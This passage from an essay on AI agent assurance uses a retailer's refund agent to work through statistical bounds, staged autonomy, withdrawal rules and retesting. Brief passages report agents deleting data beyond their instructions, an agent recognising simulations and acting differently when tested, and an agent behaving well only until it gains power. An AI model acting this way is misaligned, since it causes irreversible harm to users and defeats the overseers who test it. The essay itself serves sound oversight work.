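| Past requests checked, all found in the simulator | Bound on the missing share | Combined bound | Extra losses per month, at most |
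|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.05% | $29,300 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.09% | $10,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.40% | $3,800 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.20% | $1,900 |

If only 100 past requests had been checked, the simulation would not have improved the bound, because the combined figure would have been 3.05%, slightly worse than the 2.95% from the 100 live cases alone. The improvement comes from comparing past requests with what the simulator can do, which does not require the agent to act on any of them.

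This retailer could have lowered the bound more quickly by collecting more live cases. With 191 clean live cases instead of 100, the bound would have dropped below 1.56%, and the retailer receives another 91 requests in less than a day. Simulation is more useful for an agent that handles only ten cases a month, or one whose mistakes nobody can catch in time.

### If the simulator is too easy

The 0.2% bound depends on the assumption that, for requests the simulator can produce, the agent is no more likely to get the real request wrong than the simulated one. In the tau-bench study, the agent failed 1.64 times as often with people as with the easiest simulated customer. A factor of that size would raise the retailer's bound only to 0.26%, and the decision would not change until the factor reached about 15. OpenAI's prediction for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21. An error that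 large would raise the retailer's extra losses to about $21,000 and reverse the decision.

Paired trials can test this assumption only if the agent sometimes fails, so the retailer should use difficult requests. Employees and simulated customers could both argue for the same refunds that the policy forbids. If the agent gave in to employees in 12 of 100 trials and to simulated customers in eight of 100, the estimated factor would be 1.5, although with such small counts the true factor could be above three. The retailer would also have to assume that the factor is similar for ordinary requests.

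Some doubt about the whole argument will remain. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how wrong an assessment made beforehand can be. At a workshop, Strigini (2025) showed that when the claimed probability of a mishap is very small, such doubt can raise the overall probability far above it. Suppose the estimated chance of a mishap is one in ten million per mission, but there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is one in a hundred. The overall chance is then about one in a thousand.

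One of Strigini's remedies is a backup claim, a weaker claim that would still hold if the main one failed. The retailer's 100 live cases can support one, the 2.95% bound, which the retailer could still use if the simulation were worthless. If there is a 10% chance of that, treating both bounds as if they were true error rates gives an average of 90% × 0.2% + 10% × 2.95%, or about 0.5%, which is still well below break-even.

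### What an average hides

The calculation assumes that errors are scattered among requests, but software can repeat one error thousands of times. At the Vietnamese bank, the rule that dropped accents would have affected every customer with an accented name for as long as it stayed in place.

The retailer might sell a lamp with special return terms that the agent misreads. If 3,000 customers then claim refunds they are not due, the agent could pay out $360,000, as much as dropping the review would save in two years. Last year's requests did not include this offer, so a random sample of them could not have exposed the error. A human reviewer would probably notice the pattern on the first day. Without a reviewer, the cap of 50 unreviewed payments a day would limit the loss until someone else noticed.

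People who want to cheat can also change the mix of requests. Suppose five customers a month try a trick that always works on the agent. A random sample of 3,000 requests has a 22% chance of missing it. At five attempts a month, the trick adds only $480 to the losses, but if someone publishes it and 500 customers try it, it adds $48,000. The bound was correct for last year's customers, before the trick was widely known. So when the retailer tests each kind of fraud separately, it should also work out how much a person could gain by repeating it.

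Some harm is also irreversible. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), an article from the British accountancy institute, reports that a coding agent deleted data belonging to the software company PocketOS in nine seconds while the founder watched. It also reports that Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, tested an email agent on a dummy inbox, then let it work on the real one after telling it to confirm before acting. The real inbox was so much larger that the agent lost the instruction and began deleting emails. Few people would have thought to check whether the dummy inbox was large enough to be representative.

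A retailer can write off a wrong refund, but it can't take back personal details that its agent has sent to the wrong customer. Suppose such a leak would cost $500,000 and the agent handles 10,000 requests a month. To keep the expected cost below $1,000 a month, the agent would have to leak data in fewer than one in five million requests. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 15 million runs without a leak. It would be much cheaper to block the agent's access to other customers' details and test the block.

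### Choosing the next test

The value of information is how much seeing a test result first improves a decision, on average. A test has no value for a decision if none of its possible results could change that decision, even if the test might find many faults.

For example, suppose the retailer has not yet rechecked any live cases. It thinks there is a 60% chance that its agent wrongly pays 0.5% of requests and a 40% chance that the agent wrongly pays 3%. Dropping the review would gain $10,200 a month at the lower rate and lose $13,800 a month at the higher one, for an average gain of $600 a month. If the retailer had to decide now, it would drop the review.

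Now suppose it can first run a simulation that the better agent would pass 95% of the time and the worse agent 30% of the time. The retailer would drop the review only after a pass. Its average gain would be:

60% × 95% × $10,200 − 40% × 30% × $13,800 = $4,158

The simulation is worth about $3,560 a month to the decision, before subtracting its cost. Perfect knowledge of the error rate would be worth $5,520 a month, so no test of the error rate can be worth more than that. The next table compares some other tests.

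| Test | Better agent passes | Worse agent passes | Value per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| More unit tests of the refund limit | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| Simulation that the agent recognises half the time | 97.5% | 65% | $1,780 |
| Simulation that the agent does not recognise | 95% | 30% | $3,560 |
| Careful recheck of 200 live decisions, allowing two wrong payments | 92% | 6% | $4,700 |

The best next test is the recheck, which would cost only $1,000 for 200 live decisions at $5 each. But those decisions would provide little evidence about a fraud that five in 10,000 customers attempt, so a simulation with many fraudulent customers might be the best test after that. This ranking depends on guesses, and the retailer should vary them to see whether the ranking changes.

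The same reasoning shows when to stop adding simulated runs. Once the retailer has a bound of 0.2%, another 27,000 clean runs would lower it to about 0.11% but would not change the decision. The money would be better spent on testing for fraud or checking the simulator's fidelity.

### Extending autonomy in stages

An agent that does well in simulation need not be given full autonomy immediately. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that success in a test environment may justify small, closely monitored and preferably reversible actions in the real environment. The retailer could make the change in four stages.

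| Stage | What the agent may do | What the stage can reveal | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Decides real cases, but staff handle them | Requests missing from the simulator and disagreements with staff | How customers respond to the agent |
| Approval of each payment | Talks to customers and proposes payments | Persistent customers and faults in the live systems | Fraud that the reviewer deters |
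| Small limits | Pays up to 50 small refunds a day | Whether fraud increases without a reviewer | Errors that appear only in a busy season |
| Wider limits | Pays up to 300 small refunds a day | Seasonal changes and organised fraud | Failures too rare to have occurred yet |

The retailer's agent is already at the approval stage, but a new version could start again in shadow mode. In their checklist for companies, Huo and colleagues similarly recommend defining which decisions need review beforehand, which need it afterwards and which need none.

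*Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) proposes a staged approach for agents that interpret satellite images after disasters. The agent first analyses past emergencies, and its results are compared with the maps analysts delivered at the time. It then works on live emergencies in shadow mode, and must keep agreeing with analysts across different types of event. The organisations that will use the agent would set the pass marks. The paper found no published study of either stage for these agents.

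At the approval stage, the obvious measure is how often the reviewer corrects the agent. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes promoting an agent to the next level when this rate is low and has fallen, and a person has formally authorised the change. Taken literally, this rule would never promote an agent that needed no corrections from the start, because its rate could not fall.

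A low correction rate can also mean that the reviewer has become less attentive. If the agent wrongly pays 2% of requests, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors will correct 1.6% of requests. If inattention halves the catch rate, the correction rate drops to 0.8%, and the agent seems to have improved. Weber and Taneja recommend periodic checks with planted cases. The retailer could add known wrong payments to the reviewer's queue and count how many get through.

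### How large a step to take

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculated how far past success can justify further operation when failures are rare but serious. Their method starts with the assessor's confidence that the system has no dangerous fault. It then makes the worst-case assumption that any fault that does exist is rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon.

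| Confidence beforehand that there is no dangerous fault | Further operation with about 95% confidence of no mishap |
|---|---|
| 50% | One fifth of past operation |
| 82% | As much again as past operation |
| 90% | About five times past operation |

A language-model agent will always make some ordinary mistakes, but the retailer might be 82% confident that its harness makes data leaks impossible. After 1,000 requests without a leak, it could be 95% confident that the next 1,000 would also be leak-free. If they were, it could add another 2,000 with the same confidence, and so on. If the retailer were only 50% confident in the harness, it could add just 200 requests after the first 1,000.

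A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. If past operation supports five times as much future operation, a fleet of constant size that had run safely for a year could run for five more. A fleet that had grown steadily from nothing over that year, and kept growing at the same rate, would reach the limit in about 1.45 more years. The formulas also assume that the system and its conditions of use stay the same, so a retailer that doubled its traffic by admitting a new kind of customer could not rely on them.

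### Stopping and withdrawal rules

The bounds so far require the retailer to fix the number of cases in advance, which is awkward when new results arrive every day. Sequential tests allow for repeated checks. One kind works like a bet against the claim that the agent is too unreliable:

1. Start with an imaginary stake of $1.
2. After each correct decision, increase the stake by 1.08%.
3. After each wrong payment, cut the stake to 32% of its value.
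4. Extend the agent's autonomy if the stake reaches $20.

The percentages come from comparing the probability of each result at an error rate of 0.5% with its probability at the break-even rate of 1.56%. An agent whose error rate is at or above break-even has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however often the retailer checks the results. An agent that makes no errors reaches $20 after 280 requests, whereas a single test of fixed size would need 191. Each wrong payment adds about 106 correct decisions to the total required. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses tests of this kind that remain valid even if the auditor chooses later cases based on earlier results.

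*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applied a betting test to agents that rewrite their own instructions. Such agents usually keep any change that raises their score on a small set of questions. When the same 40 questions were repeatedly reused, 30% to 42% of the changes the agents kept brought no improvement on new questions. With the betting test, the agents kept only the one change that helped. The experiment used small models with up to three billion parameters, but a developer who keeps adjusting a prompt and rerunning the same simulation faces the same problem.

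Withdrawing autonomy should require less evidence than extending it, because the retailer can easily remove an unnecessary review. For example, staff could recheck 200 unreviewed decisions a week and restore the review if five or more were wrong. An agent with a 0.5% error rate would trigger this rule by chance about once in five years, while one with a 3% error rate would trigger it in 72% of weeks. At $5 each, the rechecks would cost about $4,300 a month, which is a substantial part of the savings, so the retailer might reduce them after a few good months.

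Some events should end the agent's autonomy at once, such as a payment above the limit, a payment without an identity check, or a gap in the records. Weber and Taneja make demotion automatic when quality falls, but a person must always approve promotion. *Soei* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for coding agents, which would lose a level of autonomy if, say, a model upgrade worsened their results on a standard set of tests. When the agent reaches the third stage, the retailer needs to keep enough trained reviewers to be able to return it to the second.

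### Retesting after a change

The trust certificate that Tuan and Sanyal propose becomes invalid after any change to the agent's code, its model or the description of the industry's rules on which the tests are based, and it also expires after a set time. These limits are safe, but they do not require the retailer to collect all its evidence again.

The two parts of the retailer's 0.2% bound need to be measured again after different changes. The error rate in simulation depends on the agent, so a new model or prompt requires another 3,000 runs. A new model also requires some new paired trials, because it may detect the simulation more often than the old one did. The share of requests missing from the simulator depends on the customers and the simulator, so the check of 3,000 past requests remains valid when only the agent changes. That check needs repeating if the retailer starts selling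 in another country, even with the same agent. A new payment tool requires new integration tests and an updated copy in the simulator.

Simulation has a clear advantage over live cases when the agent changes often. The 191 clean live decisions apply only to the version that made them. A retailer that updates its agent every two weeks would have to collect new ones after each update, but it could rerun the simulation overnight.

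*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) uses simulation in this way for AI systems that analyse data, for example to decide whether two medicines are equivalent. Before each new version goes into use, a validator freezes it and tests it on newly simulated data in which the medicines are not equivalent. The retailer could similarly test each new version of its agent on newly simulated requests that the agent should refuse under the retailer's policy. If developers reused the old requests, they might gradually fit the agent to them.

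Small declines can also add up over many updates. Suppose the retailer accepts any update that raises the error rate by no more than 0.15 percentage points. An agent that starts at 0.2% could pass every comparison and still reach 1.7% after ten updates, which is above break-even. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, avoids this by comparing each version's important abilities with those of a fixed reference version instead of the previous one. An update must also improve at least one stated objective by a margin set in advance. An accepted update handles only limited traffic before it replaces the old version. Lonkar has not tested the scheme on a real agent, and points out that restoring the old version does not undo what the new one has done.

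Changes in the conditions of use can also reduce the value of old evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a driverless car that has operated safely in winter and is about to operate in summer. In the paper's example, the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, and 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure are worth only about 120 summer ones. The value of the winter evidence also levels off as it accumulates, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is as safe.

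### Deploying before the evidence is complete

Developers of driverless cars have a harder problem than the retailer because they cannot collect enough evidence about fatal crashes before release. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, describe this problem as circular. Uncertainty about fatal crashes makes large-scale operation hard to justify, but only large-scale operation can remove that uncertainty.

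A car has a positive risk balance if it causes less harm than human drivers. Koopman and Wagner argue that a developer can rarely show this in advance with high confidence. They suggest aiming for a positive trust balance instead, in which the developer has good reason to expect acceptable safety and commits to finding out quickly if that expectation is wrong. This requires as much testing as is practicable, rigorous engineering, feedback from operation and a strong safety culture.

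To show why feedback is needed, Koopman and Wagner describe a developer that simulates 10 billion miles, using recordings of 100 million real miles, and then drives 10 million test miles. Each hazard that occurs on average once every 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings, so the simulation may lack many such hazards. The developer therefore has to monitor near misses after release and correct their causes without waiting for deaths. Koopman and Wagner reject the argument that a low initial standard is acceptable because later updates will fix the faults.

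One could object to this approach because outsiders cannot easily measure a company's safety culture, and because pedestrians bear the remaining risk without having agreed to it. Both problems are less serious for the refund agent, because the retailer bears most of the losses if it trusts the agent too much, and it will know within weeks whether the error rate is near 0.2%.

### Powers that tests may never justify

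Some powers may be too dangerous to grant on the basis of test evidence. In civil aviation, the chance of a catastrophic failure must be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this with 95% confidence from operation alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. As Bishop and colleagues explain, a system could fall short of such a requirement and still pass any test that is practical to run.

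Western aviation regulators require developers to follow strict engineering practices, rather than asking for statistical proof that software is free of dangerous design faults. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence of good engineering and independent checks, including statistical testing, usually for systems backed by other layers of protection. Neither approach transfers easily to a language model, because nobody can trace its decisions to a design as engineers can with conventional software.

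Extending an agent's autonomy in stages has another weakness if the agent might behave well only until it gains more power, because each stage completed without problems would seem to justify trusting it with more. *Trust Before Autonomy* reserves full autonomy for tasks where mistakes matter little, such as filtering out cloudy satellite images.

The usual reply is that refusing autonomy also has drawbacks. Koopman and Wagner note that a main reason to deploy driverless cars quickly is to reduce the harm that human drivers cause. If the refund agent's error rate really is 0.2%, human review stops 16 wrong payments a month at a cost of about $940 each, and customers wait longer for their money. The reviewer also misses some wrong payments, so keeping a person in charge does not remove the risk.

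The strength of this reply depends on whether the power can be divided into smaller ones. The refund agent can do its whole job with capped payments, so the retailer loses almost nothing by refusing it unrestricted access to the payment system. No test result would justify granting that access because, in Lonkar's words, "a confidence bound cannot replace a permission boundary". A driverless car, however, needs full control of its brakes and steering to drive at all, and a person could not approve each movement in time. Regulators can restrict its roads, speed and weather, but within those limits they must either trust it with people's lives or leave the driving to humans, who also cause fatal crashes.
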